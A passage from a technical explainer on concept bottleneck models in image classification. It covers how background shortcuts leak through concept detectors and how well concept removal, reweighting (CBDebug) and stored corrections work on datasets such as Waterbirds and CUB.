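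The CBMs still misclassified almost half the birds. The independent CBM's label predictor learned only from annotated bird attributes, which are the same whatever the scene, so it could not have learned the backgrounds. Its additional errors must have come through the detector, which got about eight of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph, compared with about four on ordinary CUB. Some of those mistakes may have occurred because the pasted images are harder in general, which the published comparison can't rule out because it has no test set with the original pairings. But the most likely cause is that the detector relied on the background. Editing the concept values could not have identified this cause, because an oracle would have replaced the wrong values without revealing why they were wrong.

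### Do detectors use the right part of the image?

A more direct approach is to find which pixels a detector responds to. Margeloiu and colleagues did this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an output. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the methods they tried highlighted the leg. A follow-up, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), found the same on CUB with other methods. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit CBMs, so the maps alone aren't conclusive.

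Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed the images instead. They blacked out either the part of the bird that a concept describes or an unrelated part, and measured how far the concept's value moved on a scale from 0 to 1. If the detector for tail colour uses the tail, hiding the tail should move the value much more than hiding the head.

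| Images | Change after hiding the relevant part | Change after hiding an unrelated part |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.113 | 0.107 |

On CUB, it made almost no difference which part Raman and colleagues hid. In one example, the model still predicted the tail colour after they had covered the tail, and they conclude that such models infer it from the body or head. Newer designs didn't help much. The two figures were 0.035 and 0.034 for concept embedding models, and 0.053 and 0.052 for label-free CBMs. A detector that hardly reacts when the tail is hidden isn't using the tail, so smaller figures don't indicate an improvement.

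The simple shapes are informative because each position in the image held a triangle or a square independently of the others, so one shape couldn't help predict another. The detector mostly used the right region. But when Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging pixel changes outside that region, they could shift the concept values of seven-layer detectors by more than 0.9, even though those detectors were perfectly accurate on normal images. Such changes are unlikely to occur in a real photograph, so the masking results are better evidence about ordinary use.

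Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, argued that the problem comes from CUB's labels and not from CBMs as such. They made pictures of three playing cards, with the individual cards as concepts and the poker hand as the label. When the cards came in varied combinations, 70% to 80% of the positive saliency for most concepts fell on the correct card. They then fixed the cards in each hand, so that the two, three and four of hearts, for instance, always appeared together. Because the training data no longer required the model to tell these cards apart, the saliency for most cards no longer fell in the right place, even though the detectors were still 99.99% accurate.

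Results on chest x-rays were less clear. The saliency maps differed between findings when each image was labelled individually, but they all highlighted similar regions when every image in a class shared the same labels. Even for the concepts that were localized best, less than 40% of the positive saliency fell inside the areas that radiologists had marked. Varied, accurate labels seem necessary for a detector to rely on the relevant part of an image, but they may not be sufficient on real images.

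CUB's labels are troublesome because the majority vote gives every bird of a species the same values. Saralajew and colleagues compared those values with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agreed only about 82% of the time. A detector that relied only on what is visible would therefore score about 82% on the usual measure. Published detectors can score around 95% only by predicting what is typical of the species, including the colour of legs that are out of the frame.

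To see where such predictions come from, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so they could trace a score to its patch without a saliency method. When they trained the model on species-level labels, the patch was near the head for 80% of the head concepts they checked, but near the body for only 18% of the body concepts. The model was using the head, which is highly distinctive of the species, to predict concepts about the rest of the bird. When they trained it on the labels of individual photographs, the figures changed to 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, but remained low for tails (8%) and legs (4%).

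The head differs from the lake as a spurious feature because it is part of the bird. A detector that infers wing colour from the head should therefore cope with a new background, but it will fail when a bird has an unusual combination of parts. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SUB, a set of synthetic bird images in which one attribute has been swapped for another. Six kinds of CBM trained on CUB detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, worse than chance, even though five of the six had concept accuracies of 95% or 96% on ordinary photographs.

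Alshami and colleagues also measured how much of a concept's saliency fell inside the annotated region. For the same ordinary CBM on CUB, the share was 22%, 28% or 65% depending on the saliency method, which supports the old doubt about these methods. Scores on two datasets of object parts were lower, at about 5% to 23%. Small parts make low scores likely, because a map spread evenly over the image would score only the fraction of the image that the part occupies. The masking and substitution tests don't have this problem, and they also suggest that concept predictions rely on features outside the annotated region.

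A badly grounded detector also affects what a correction means. If the value for "curved beak" tracks the species rather than the beak, an $f$ trained on those values learns to treat it as evidence of the species. When a person inspects the beak and changes the value, $f$ still treats it as evidence of the species, though it now describes the beak. Saralajew and colleagues make this argument but didn't test interventions.

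Some newer models are designed to tie concepts to the right image regions. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) trains the detector on marked regions as well as concept labels. For parts that cover less than 1% of the image, its model located the right region 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three other models. The prototype models of Colamonaco and colleagues let a user see example image parts for each concept and delete the wrong ones. On coloured digits with deliberately noisy labels, deleting wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%. But on CUB, that model treats the whole photograph as one part, so a prototype of a bird still includes its background.

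### Explaining a mistake by changing concepts

Researchers can ask what-if questions of an ordinary classifier too, although it has no concept values to overwrite. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, start from an image that the classifier gets wrong and search for the concept changes that would put it right. Each concept has a concept activation vector $v_j$, a direction in the network's activations that separates images with the concept from images without it. In outline, the program looks for amounts $w_j$ that minimise

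$$L_Y\Big(u\big(z + \textstyle\sum_j w_j v_j\big),\; y\Big) + \text{penalty}(w),$$

where $z$ is the image's activations, $u$ the rest of the network and $y$ the correct label. The penalty favours small changes to few concepts. A positive $w_j$ adds the concept, and a negative one takes it away.

In one example from Abid and colleagues, a classifier gave a picture of a zebra a 78% probability of being an African crocodile. The search returned 0.43 for "field" and −0.79 for "water", meaning that more field and less water would have made the classifier more likely to recognise the zebra. A developer might therefore collect pictures of zebras in more varied places. When Abid and colleagues trained models on data with known spurious correlations, the method identified the correlation from a single misclassified image. Clinicians also confirmed some of its findings about mistakes in two medical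 applications.

This search reverses the landbird test, in which a person chose to change the water concept and observed the predicted label. The program instead starts with the correct label and looks for concepts, such as water, whose change would produce it. It can cover many concepts that nobody suspected, but it is only run when the model makes a mistake and the correct label is known. A waterbird on a lake that the model classifies correctly because of the water would not trigger the search.

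The result also depends on how well the concept vectors represent their concepts. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that a linear probe can classify a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that accompany it. If the vector for "water" partly encodes reeds or grey light, moving along it changes those features too, and their effect is wrongly attributed to water.

Other methods produce an altered image, called a visual counterfactual, that the classifier labels differently. Because the altered image goes through the whole network, these methods can in principle expose a cue in any of the three places. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses the example of a classifier for smiling. If the mouth changes, the classifier is probably using the right feature, but if something unrelated to smiling changes, it may have learned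 a shortcut. Ideally only one concept should change at a time, but this is hard to achieve because the quickest way across a classifier's decision boundary may alter several things at once. For a blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA, where few blond people are men, an edit that changed both the hair and the apparent sex would not show which of them mattered. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) addresses this by learning a dictionary of separate directions and moving along them one at a time.

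### Switching off internal features

Sparse autoencoders and similar tools can suggest candidate concepts that nobody had to name in advance. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined seven ImageNet classes for which earlier work had reported spurious correlations. For each class, the researchers took one image containing the spurious feature and traced which internal features led to the prediction. The spurious feature was among them every time. Switching it off made the model rely on it less and reduced accuracy only slightly, which is better evidence of reliance than the trace alone. But because the researchers already knew these classes had a problem, the experiment doesn't show how often the method would find an unsuspected shortcut or raise a false alarm.

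A feature that has little effect when switched off is harder to interpret. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, blurring the image regions where selected features were active reduced the evidence for the predicted aircraft more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the features had much smaller effects and never changed the final prediction. The classifier clearly used those regions, but it probably spreads the evidence from them over many features, so losing one makes little difference.

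The same thing can happen with named concepts. Suppose the toy model had three concepts, "water background", "waves" and "reflections", each with a weight of 1, instead of one concept with a weight of 3. All three are present in the landbird's photograph, so the score is still 1.1. Setting any one of them to 0 lowers the score to 0.1, and the label stays "waterbird". Setting all three to 0 lowers it to −1.9, and the label changes to "landbird". A user who changed only one concept at a time would never see the label change and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't rely on the background. Related concepts therefore need testing together as well as individually.

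### What the label's response can't settle

Changing one concept without changing those that usually accompany it also creates combinations that rarely occur in reality, such as waves without water. If the three water concepts always appeared together in training, the data would not determine how $f$ should divide the weight among them. Weights of 3, 0 and 0 would fit as well as 1, 1 and 1, but removing "water background" would flip the first model's label and not the second's. This difference would arise by chance in training and would not reflect how much either model relied on water overall. A label predictor with several layers can respond even more erratically to unfamiliar combinations. Interventions on CUB often create such combinations because its species-level labels cover so few of the possible ones.

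Even a clear response to changing a concept is evidence only about the model. As in the swelling and arthritis example, it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the thing the concept represents. It also doesn't predict what the model would do with a photograph of the same landbird over a field, because the light, the bird's posture and the detector's other values might all differ.

The most serious limitation is that a user can change only the concepts the model names. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) points out that CBMs with annotated concepts can also learn shortcuts, but that these stay hidden among the other concepts. Models that discover their own concepts are more likely to list a background as a concept, which an expert can then object to. The CBMs tested on TravelingBirds had 112 concepts, all of them attributes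 of birds, so a user had no "coffee shop" or "forest path" concept to switch off.

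## Does deleting a spurious concept end the classifier's reliance on it?

Setting "water background" to 0 corrected the label of one landbird over a lake. The next such photograph would still get the wrong label, because the weight on water stayed at 3. A person who decides that water should never count can set that weight to 0 instead. This is concept removal. For a linear label predictor, it amounts to making the same what-if change to every image. The toy model's score becomes

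$$s = 2 \times \text{webbed feet} + 1 \times \text{hooked beak} - 2.5.$$

Deleting the water concept can make correct predictions wrong. Suppose the detector gives an ordinary waterbird on a lake 0.7 for webbed feet and 0.5 for hooked beak. The deletion lowers the bird's score from 2.4 to −0.6, so the model now calls it a landbird. This happens because the constant of −2.5 suited a model that also counted the water. One repair is to scale up the remaining weights until they add up to the old total. The three original weights added up to 6, and the feet and beak weights add up to 3, so both are doubled.

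| Photograph | Webbed feet | Hooked beak | Original score | Water removed | Water removed, other weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on a lake | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.3 |
| Landbird over a lake | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| The same landbird, if the lake misleads the detector | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

With doubled weights, the model classifies the first two birds correctly. The last row is the case from the previous section in which the lake also raises the detector's values for the feet and beak. Removal doesn't change the detector, so the model still predicts "waterbird". Doubling the other weights raises the probability of that wrong prediction from 0.52 to 0.94.

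### The first edits to whole models

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, moved from correcting single images to editing the model. A post-hoc CBM starts from a network that someone has already trained. It takes the network's activations $z$ for an image and measures how far they extend along each concept's activation vector $v_i$:

$$\hat{c}_i = \frac{z \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}.$$

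A linear model with few non-zero weights then learns to predict the label from these values. The vectors come from 50 pairs of example images per concept, or from CLIP's text encoder. The training images themselves need no concept labels.

To test edits, the researchers used MetaShift, a collection of everyday photographs sorted by which objects appear together. They could therefore choose training and test images that differed in one accompanying object. In one case, every training image of a table also contained a dog, and the test images showed tables with cats. The edit set the weight of "dog" to 0 for the class "table" only. Across ten such shifts, average accuracy changed as follows:

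| Model | Unedited | Concept removed | Removed and rescaled | Fine-tuned on test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM with a residual channel | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Removing the spurious concept without rescaling gained only three points. Removal with rescaling achieved almost half the gain of fine-tuning, which needs images from the new conditions. The edit needs no images, but someone has to know which concept is spurious. The residual channel made the edit less effective, probably because the channel still carried information about the dog.

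The results varied a lot between shifts. For cars photographed with cats in training and dogs in testing, the rescaled edit raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, the same as fine-tuning. For beds with dogs in training and cats in testing, it didn't change accuracy. Most of these figures rest on about 50 test images, so a single image changes accuracy by about two percentage points.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested whether people could find the spurious concepts. Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers each edited models for nine shifts. For each model, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to remove. Nobody told them what the spurious object was or how accurate the model was. They removed an average of 3.7 concepts per model, which took about 34 seconds.

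The participants' edits raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%, and all 30 participants improved the average accuracy of their nine models. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy to 60.4%. A program that used test images to pick the most helpful removals reached 74.0%, and fine-tuning reached 82.4%. The participants' edits raised accuracy from 52% to 79% for keyboards that had always appeared with cats, but only from 42% to 46% for televisions that had always appeared with fireplaces. Fine-tuning reached 88% on the televisions.

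The gain on keyboards doesn't seem to have come at the expense of other classes, as it would have if the edit had simply made the model answer "keyboard" more often. Accuracy over all five classes rose from 80.3% to 82.2% on average, about what a ten-point gain in one class out of five would produce.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, confirmed that post-hoc CBMs stay close to the original network's accuracy and don't need labelled concept data. They could not reproduce the benefit of editing. On MetaShift, removal changed accuracy from 86.37% to 86.39%, and rescaling made no difference. In their user study, people's edits lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3%, slightly below the 74.1% after random removals.

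Accuracy also ended below the unedited model's, at 74.7%, when the program picked the most helpful removals. Removals therefore seem to have had little potential to improve these models. The models also started about 20 points higher than those in the original experiments. If Midavaine and colleagues measured accuracy over all classes, that would explain the higher start, and a ten-point gain in one class would raise the overall figure by about two points. The gain in the first experiment was still much smaller than that, at only 0.02 points.

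*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) repeated the removal on beds that had always appeared with cats in training. After the removal of "cat", a linear CBM recognised none of the beds that appeared with dogs, whereas the same kind of edit on the same shift had raised accuracy from 68% to 70% in 2023. The newer linear model could use only a few concepts, so it may have had almost nothing else to recognise a bed by. A model that passes each concept through its own curve before adding up the results kept 82% accuracy on the beds. The researchers take this as evidence that its concepts are more independent of the shortcut. The linear model may instead have failed because removing a large positive weight left "bed" unable to compete with the other classes, as in the toy model before rescaling.

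### Keeping only the bird

The same edit is possible in any CBM with a linear label predictor, including label-free CBMs. Those models often depend on leakage, so the value for "orange beak" may still contain information about the lake after "water" is deleted.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, tested a large removal of concepts in a model that learns its own concepts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and named each feature with the closest match among 20,000 common English words. They then trained a linear classifier to separate waterbirds from landbirds using only five concepts per class. In the training images, but not in the test images, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land.

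The researchers made two opposite edits. One kept only the concepts related to birds, and the other removed exactly those.

| Test group | Before editing | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
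| All images | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |

Keeping only bird concepts raised worst-group accuracy by about 14 points and slightly lowered accuracy on familiar combinations of bird and background. But the background still affected the model's predictions. The model was 36 points less accurate on waterbirds over land than on waterbirds over water before the edit, and 20 points less accurate afterwards. Every remaining concept had a name related to birds, so the background probably caused most of the remaining gap by changing the values of those concepts.

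Images of birds on their usual backgrounds would have been a poor test of the edit. A model with no bird concepts still correctly classified 95.0% of landbirds on land and 85.8% of waterbirds on water. A developer whose test images had the same backgrounds as the training images might barely notice whether the model was missing its bird concepts or its background concepts.

People may also delete the wrong concept because its name is inaccurate. *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman, Kasteleyn et al., 2025) supported the method's core ideas, but less strongly than the original work had. Many active features did not match their assigned names. Someone who edits such a model by name could delete a useful bird feature and keep a background feature misnamed "feathers". The paper also proposed a better way to match names to features. People found the resulting features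 more interpretable, but accuracy fell slightly.

### From a list of bad concepts to new training weights

Enouen and Galhotra describe two ways that deleting a concept can fail. The remaining concepts may encode part of what the person deleted, or the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that it never learned to use better ones. Their method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model after the deletion, using the person's list of unwanted concepts to change how much each training image counts.

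Suppose a user marks "beach" and "lake" as spurious. The program first runs the detector on every training image and records its values for these two concepts. These values estimate how much of the unwanted background each image contains, even though the user has judged only a few words.

The next step, called permutation weighting, looks for images that go against the spurious pattern. The program makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the labels at random, so that the background no longer predicts the label. It then trains a small classifier to tell real pairs of label and background from shuffled ones. If $\eta$ is the estimated probability that an image's pair comes from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is

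$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}.$$

Pairs that are rare in the real data but common after shuffling get a large weight. The group sizes in Waterbirds make it possible to work one out by hand, if we assume that the detector identifies the background perfectly. The training set has 4,795 images, of which 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have a land background. After shuffling, the expected number of waterbirds on land is

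$$\frac{1113 \times 3554}{4795} \approx 825.$$

The real data contain only 56. A perfect classifier that saw a waterbird on land would therefore give $\eta = 825 / (825 + 56) \approx 0.94$, and the weight would be $825/56 \approx 14.7$. The same calculation for the other groups gives the ideal weights below, next to the average weights that CBDebug assigned from one user's marks:

| Group | Training images | Expected after shuffling | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
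|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights make the background a weaker predictor of the label but don't stop it from being one, probably because the concept values are an imperfect record of the background. With ideal weights, land backgrounds would make up 74% of the total weight for each kind of bird. With CBDebug's weights, they make up about 39% for waterbirds, up from 5% before reweighting, and 88% for landbirds.

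Large weights also make training unstable, since a few dozen images can dominate it. CBDebug therefore alters some of the images that fit the spurious pattern, which have low weights. For example, it might blend a photo of a waterbird on a lake (75%) with a picture of bamboo (25%) and keep the label "waterbird". It then retrains the model on the altered and reweighted images.

### What six users' deletions achieved

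Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug with six computer science graduate students on a post-hoc CBM with about 10 to 30 CLIP concepts and on PIP-Net, whose 100 to 200 concepts are recurring image patches. For the post-hoc CBM, the students marked words on a list to which the researchers had deliberately added background terms. For PIP-Net, they saw the ten training patches that activated each concept most strongly and marked those that didn't show the right object.

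These were the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign:

| Procedure | Post-hoc CBM | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 71.9% ± 2.7 |
| Removal only | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 74.4% ± 2.2 |
| Removal and plain retraining | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 72.5% ± 1.0 |
| Image changes only | 25.9% ± 11.4 | 75.5% ± 2.9 |
| Reweighting only | 55.6% ± 15.2 | 74.2% ± 4.8 |
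| CBDebug | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 79.4% ± 4.3 |

On average, deleting the spurious concepts nearly halved the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy, which was already far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the model, with so few concepts, had relied on the dominant shortcut instead of useful concepts. The constant term and the relative size of the weights may also have lowered accuracy, as in the toy model. PIP-Net, which had many more concepts left after the deletion, gained 2.5 points.

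CBDebug doubled the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy, but results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points across six sessions (three training runs with two users each). Reweighting alone did slightly better, but the difference is far too small to mean much with so much variation. It also had higher average accuracy, at 80.0% compared with 73.6%. So for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, the reweighting accounts for the improvement, and there is no sign that altering the images helped. For PIP-Net, reweighting and altering the images together did better than either alone.

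When two users chose what to delete from the same post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, they agreed on only 51% of concepts on average, compared with 98% for PIP-Net. Some of the spread may therefore come from differences between users and some from training.

The researchers also used a version of MetaShift in which the task is to tell cats from dogs and the spurious feature is whether the photo was taken indoors or outdoors. Removal lowered the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy from 84.5% to 73.9%, but CBDebug raised it to 89.3%. For PIP-Net, removal raised worst-group accuracy from 52.4% to 55.0%, and CBDebug raised it to 57.3%.

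ProtoPDebug, an earlier method for patch-based models, stores patches of the unwanted concepts and penalises the detector during retraining for responding to them. In Enouen and Galhotra's comparison, this left PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy essentially unchanged, at 71.6% on Waterbirds and 52.4% on MetaShift. The penalty trains the detector to ignore particular patches, but any other sign of the background still helps to classify the retraining images.

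It is less clear how much of the improvement required a person. Learning from Failure needs no list of unwanted concepts, because it uses the course of training to estimate which images go against a shortcut. With PIP-Net, it reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. CBDebug was four points better on Waterbirds and about one point better on MetaShift. A person's list offers control that an automatic method lacks, since an expert may want to keep a feature that looks spurious but will be reliable in practice.

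### How the background comes back

When Enouen and Galhotra removed spurious concepts and retrained without changing the data, the label predictor's weights shifted to other background concepts. In one post-hoc CBM, the five most important concepts for "landbird" originally included "forest" and "tree". After retraining, these were gone, but "bamboo" had joined the top five. For "waterbird", "harbor" and "lake" disappeared and "water" received a large weight. In the MetaShift model, the top concepts for "cat" included "bookcase" originally and "bedroom" after retraining.

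A sparse label predictor makes such substitutions likely. While "forest" and "tree" are available to indicate a land background, "bamboo" adds little information, so training gives it little or no weight. A user who looks only at the concepts the model relies on may therefore have no reason to delete it. Once the other two are gone, "bamboo" becomes the best remaining sign of the background. The background still predicts the label in the training images as well as before, so retraining is likely to give "bamboo" more weight.

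After CBDebug, the top five concepts for both classes were all attributes of birds, such as "duck-like body" and "hawk-like body". This is encouraging, but a concept's name doesn't show whether its value also depends on the background. In the post-hoc CBM, retraining changes only the label predictor, so every concept value stays the same. If CLIP's value for "olive upper tail" rises when a bird stands among green leaves, it still rises after CBDebug. A second round of deletion could remove "bamboo", but it couldn't remove background information from a concept that the person wants to keep. PIP-Net's retraining also changes the detector, but its worst-group accuracy of 79.4% was still 14 points below its average.

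CBDebug also treats a concept as spurious for every class in the task. If the classes include both tables and dogs, the concept "dog" may be a shortcut for tables but the main evidence for dogs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could delete the concept for tables alone, but CBDebug's weights would reduce its link with both labels.

### Letting a language model choose the deletions

Enouen and Galhotra repeated the post-hoc CBM experiments with GPT-3.5 in place of the users. They asked it whether each concept was a physical attribute of the object or something that might only accompany the object. GPT-3.5 marked more concepts as spurious than the users did. On Waterbirds, removing those concepts without any other change cut worst-group accuracy to 2.5%, but CBDebug raised it to 58.3%. That was somewhat higher than with the users' marks, and the spread was smaller. Reweighting alone reached 61.9%.

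On CelebA's blond-hair task, the original model used "male face" as its top concept for dark hair, and its worst-group accuracy was 8.7%. Plain retraining and CBDebug both dropped that concept. Plain retraining raised worst-group accuracy to only 22.2%, and the retrained model relied mainly on "building", "counter" and "ceiling", which are also poor signs of dark hair. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%, so the model became less accurate on some other groups.

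### Moving the edit into an ordinary network

All these methods edit a CBM. A developer who wants to keep an ordinary network can build a CBM that imitates it, edit the CBM, and then train the network to imitate the edited CBM. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CBM-HNMU.

The program first finds a small group of classes that the network often confuses, such as several kinds of flower. It extracts visual patterns from the network's activations and uses CLIP to score how well the patterns match concepts written by a language model. A linear label predictor then learns to use those scores to reproduce the network's outputs for the confused classes.

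The program chooses which concepts to delete automatically. Using labelled validation images, it adds up how much each concept lowers the score of the correct class or raises the score of a wrong one. It then sets the weights of the most harmful concepts to 0 for the class concerned. Finally, it trains the original network to match the edited CBM on the confused classes and the network's own earlier outputs on all the others.

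Accuracy rose in every reported combination of network and dataset, by about one percentage point on average. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, from 80.9% to 83.6%. In one example, a network confused sword lilies with bougainvilleas because of a spike in the centre of the flower. After the edit, the importance of the related visual pattern fell from 0.11 to 0.05, so the network still relied on it, but less than before.

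Choosing which concepts to delete explains only part of the improvement. When Xiong and colleagues repeated the procedure with random deletions for two networks on three datasets, they still got about 40% of the total gain, so the additional training must account for some of it. The benefit also shrank when they applied the method to all classes at once, because the simple CBM then imitated the network less well.

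None of the five datasets was built to test reliance on a spurious feature, and the experiments measure only ordinary accuracy. The program also selects concepts by starting from mistakes, as the search by Abid and colleagues does, so it would miss a shortcut that causes no mistakes on the validation images.

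## Does a correction made on one image help with later images?

An ordinary concept intervention doesn't help with later images, because it doesn't change the model's weights. If a later photo shows the waterbird from the forest in the same shadow, the person will have to correct its feet again. Deleting a concept does affect later images, but it can't make the detector better at recognizing feet in the shade.

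### Storing corrections and looking them up

In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) store corrections for reuse. Their concept bottleneck memory model adds two lists to a finished CBM without changing the CBM itself. The first list holds an encoding of each image the model got wrong, which is the set of numbers that enters the detector's last layer. The second holds the correction for each of those images.

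For a new image, the program computes the encoding and finds the nearest one in the memory by straight-line distance. If that distance is at most a threshold $t_d$, the program overwrites the new image's concept values with the stored correction, and $f$ computes the label from the result. Otherwise the CBM predicts as usual.

Suppose the encodings have only two numbers, and the memory contains the forest waterbird at (3, 1) with the correction "webbed feet = 1". Three new photographs arrive:

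| New photograph | Encoding | Distance | Threshold of 0.8 | Threshold of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same waterbird, slightly turned | (3.4, 1.3) | 0.5 | Reuses the correction | Reuses the correction |
| A pigeon in the same shadow | (3.6, 1.8) | 1.0 | No change | Reuses the correction, wrongly |
| A waterbird with muddy feet on a beach | (6, 5) | 5.0 | No change | No change |

If the detector gives the pigeon the same values it gave the waterbird, the pigeon's score starts at −1.5, and the model correctly predicts "landbird". Reusing the correction raises the score to 0.1 and makes the label wrong. The muddy waterbird has the same problem as the original bird, but its photograph looks too different to match at either threshold.

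Steinmann and colleagues therefore look for the largest distance threshold at which reuse is safe. Ideally, a stored correction would never turn a right prediction into a wrong one. A looser condition requires only that overall accuracy doesn't fall, so reuse can make some predictions wrong if it fixes at least as many others. To choose the threshold, the program fills the memory with mistakes from the validation images, simulates their corrections from the annotations, and tests different distances on the training images.

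### What the memory achieved

The experiments covered birds and digits. For the digits, the concepts are the numerals 0 to 9 and the label is "odd" or "even". One digit test removed 95% of the nines from the training data. Another used digits whose colours were a misleading cue in training. In the last, a CBM trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) was tested on photographed house numbers (SVHN).

| Test | CBM | With memory | Fine-tuned on the same data | Images the memory selected | Accuracy on those images |
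|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered CUB photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% | 289 | 5.0% → 88.7% |
| Digits with few nines | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 416 | 22.5% → 93.7% |
| Coloured digits | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% | 913 | 20.1% → 85.9% |
| MNIST to SVHN | 51.0% | 57.3% | – | 7,809 | 39.9% → 60.8% |

On CUB, the last column covers only about 5% of the test images, so its 84-point rise adds about four points overall. The memory missed 87% of the CBM's mistakes on CUB, but it reapplied corrections to fewer than 1% of the images that the CBM already had right. Steinmann and colleagues wanted this balance because they cared more about not reusing corrections wrongly than about catching every mistake.

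The CUB result is weak evidence that correcting one bird helps with another. The researchers stored corrections for the ordinary test photographs, then tested the model on copies of the same photographs with changed colours, blur, blacked-out areas or noise, so the nearest stored image was probably often the original. The corrections also covered nearly the whole concept list, since concept accuracy on the selected images rose from 86.4% to 99.0%. CUB sets concept values by species, so the memory came close to copying the answer from one version of a photograph to another. Even then, two kinds of noise changed the encodings so much that the memory matched far fewer images.

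The digit tests used new images, so they are better evidence of generalisation. The memory did best relative to fine-tuning on the digit set with few nines. The CBM had been trained on so few nines that it kept making the same kind of mistake, so stored corrections could be reused on later images. On ordinary MNIST, there were no corrections to reuse, because the CBM was already 97.7% accurate and its mistakes had little in common.

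On the coloured digits, fine-tuning improved results about three times as much as the memory did. The corrections came from images without the misleading colours. Training on such images can make the detector rely less on colour, whereas the memory can fix only images that resemble a stored mistake.

The gain on SVHN required many corrections. The researchers drew them from a fifth of SVHN's 73,257 training images. If the CBM got about half of those wrong, as it did on the test images, the memory held roughly 7,000 corrections. Even so, 39% of the selected test images still had the wrong label after reuse. Randomly guessing odd or even would be right half the time, so the 57.3% accuracy improves on a model that barely worked but is still too low for a usable classifier.

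### Asking a person to check

The program can also use the same memory to flag images for a person to correct, without changing any values itself. It stores images that had both a wrong label and low concept accuracy, which leaves out mistakes that arose in $f$ alone. It flags a new image if at least $k$ stored mistakes lie within the threshold. On CUB, $k$ ranged from 2 to 4 and the threshold was 10 or 11, compared with 3.5 for automatic reuse. A looser threshold makes sense here because a false alarm only takes up some of the person's time.

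Steinmann and colleagues compared this with the usual way of finding likely mistakes, flagging images whose predicted label has a low probability. On ordinary CUB images, the two methods performed about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.848 for the memory and 0.837 for the label's probability. The memory was clearly better when the training data contained a shortcut. In one version of CUB, every training image had a small coloured patch that gave away its species, but the test images had no patch. There, the memory scored 0.851, against 0.774 for the label's probability. On the coloured digits, the scores were 0.834 and 0.657. Both methods had a small number of images without the shortcut, and the memory method used them more effectively.

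The memory was much worse on ordinary MNIST, at 0.646 compared with 0.933. A developer who doesn't know which kind of mistake to expect can combine the two methods. The combination performed at least as well as the better method in all four main tests.

When an oracle then corrected the flagged CUB images, accuracy rose by 75.5% of the largest possible gain, compared with 70.1% for images selected by the label's probability and 34.3% for images selected at random. Correcting ten of the 28 concept groups gave about 60% of the maximum improvement, and correcting groups beyond the 19th added almost nothing.

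### Memory or fine-tuning?

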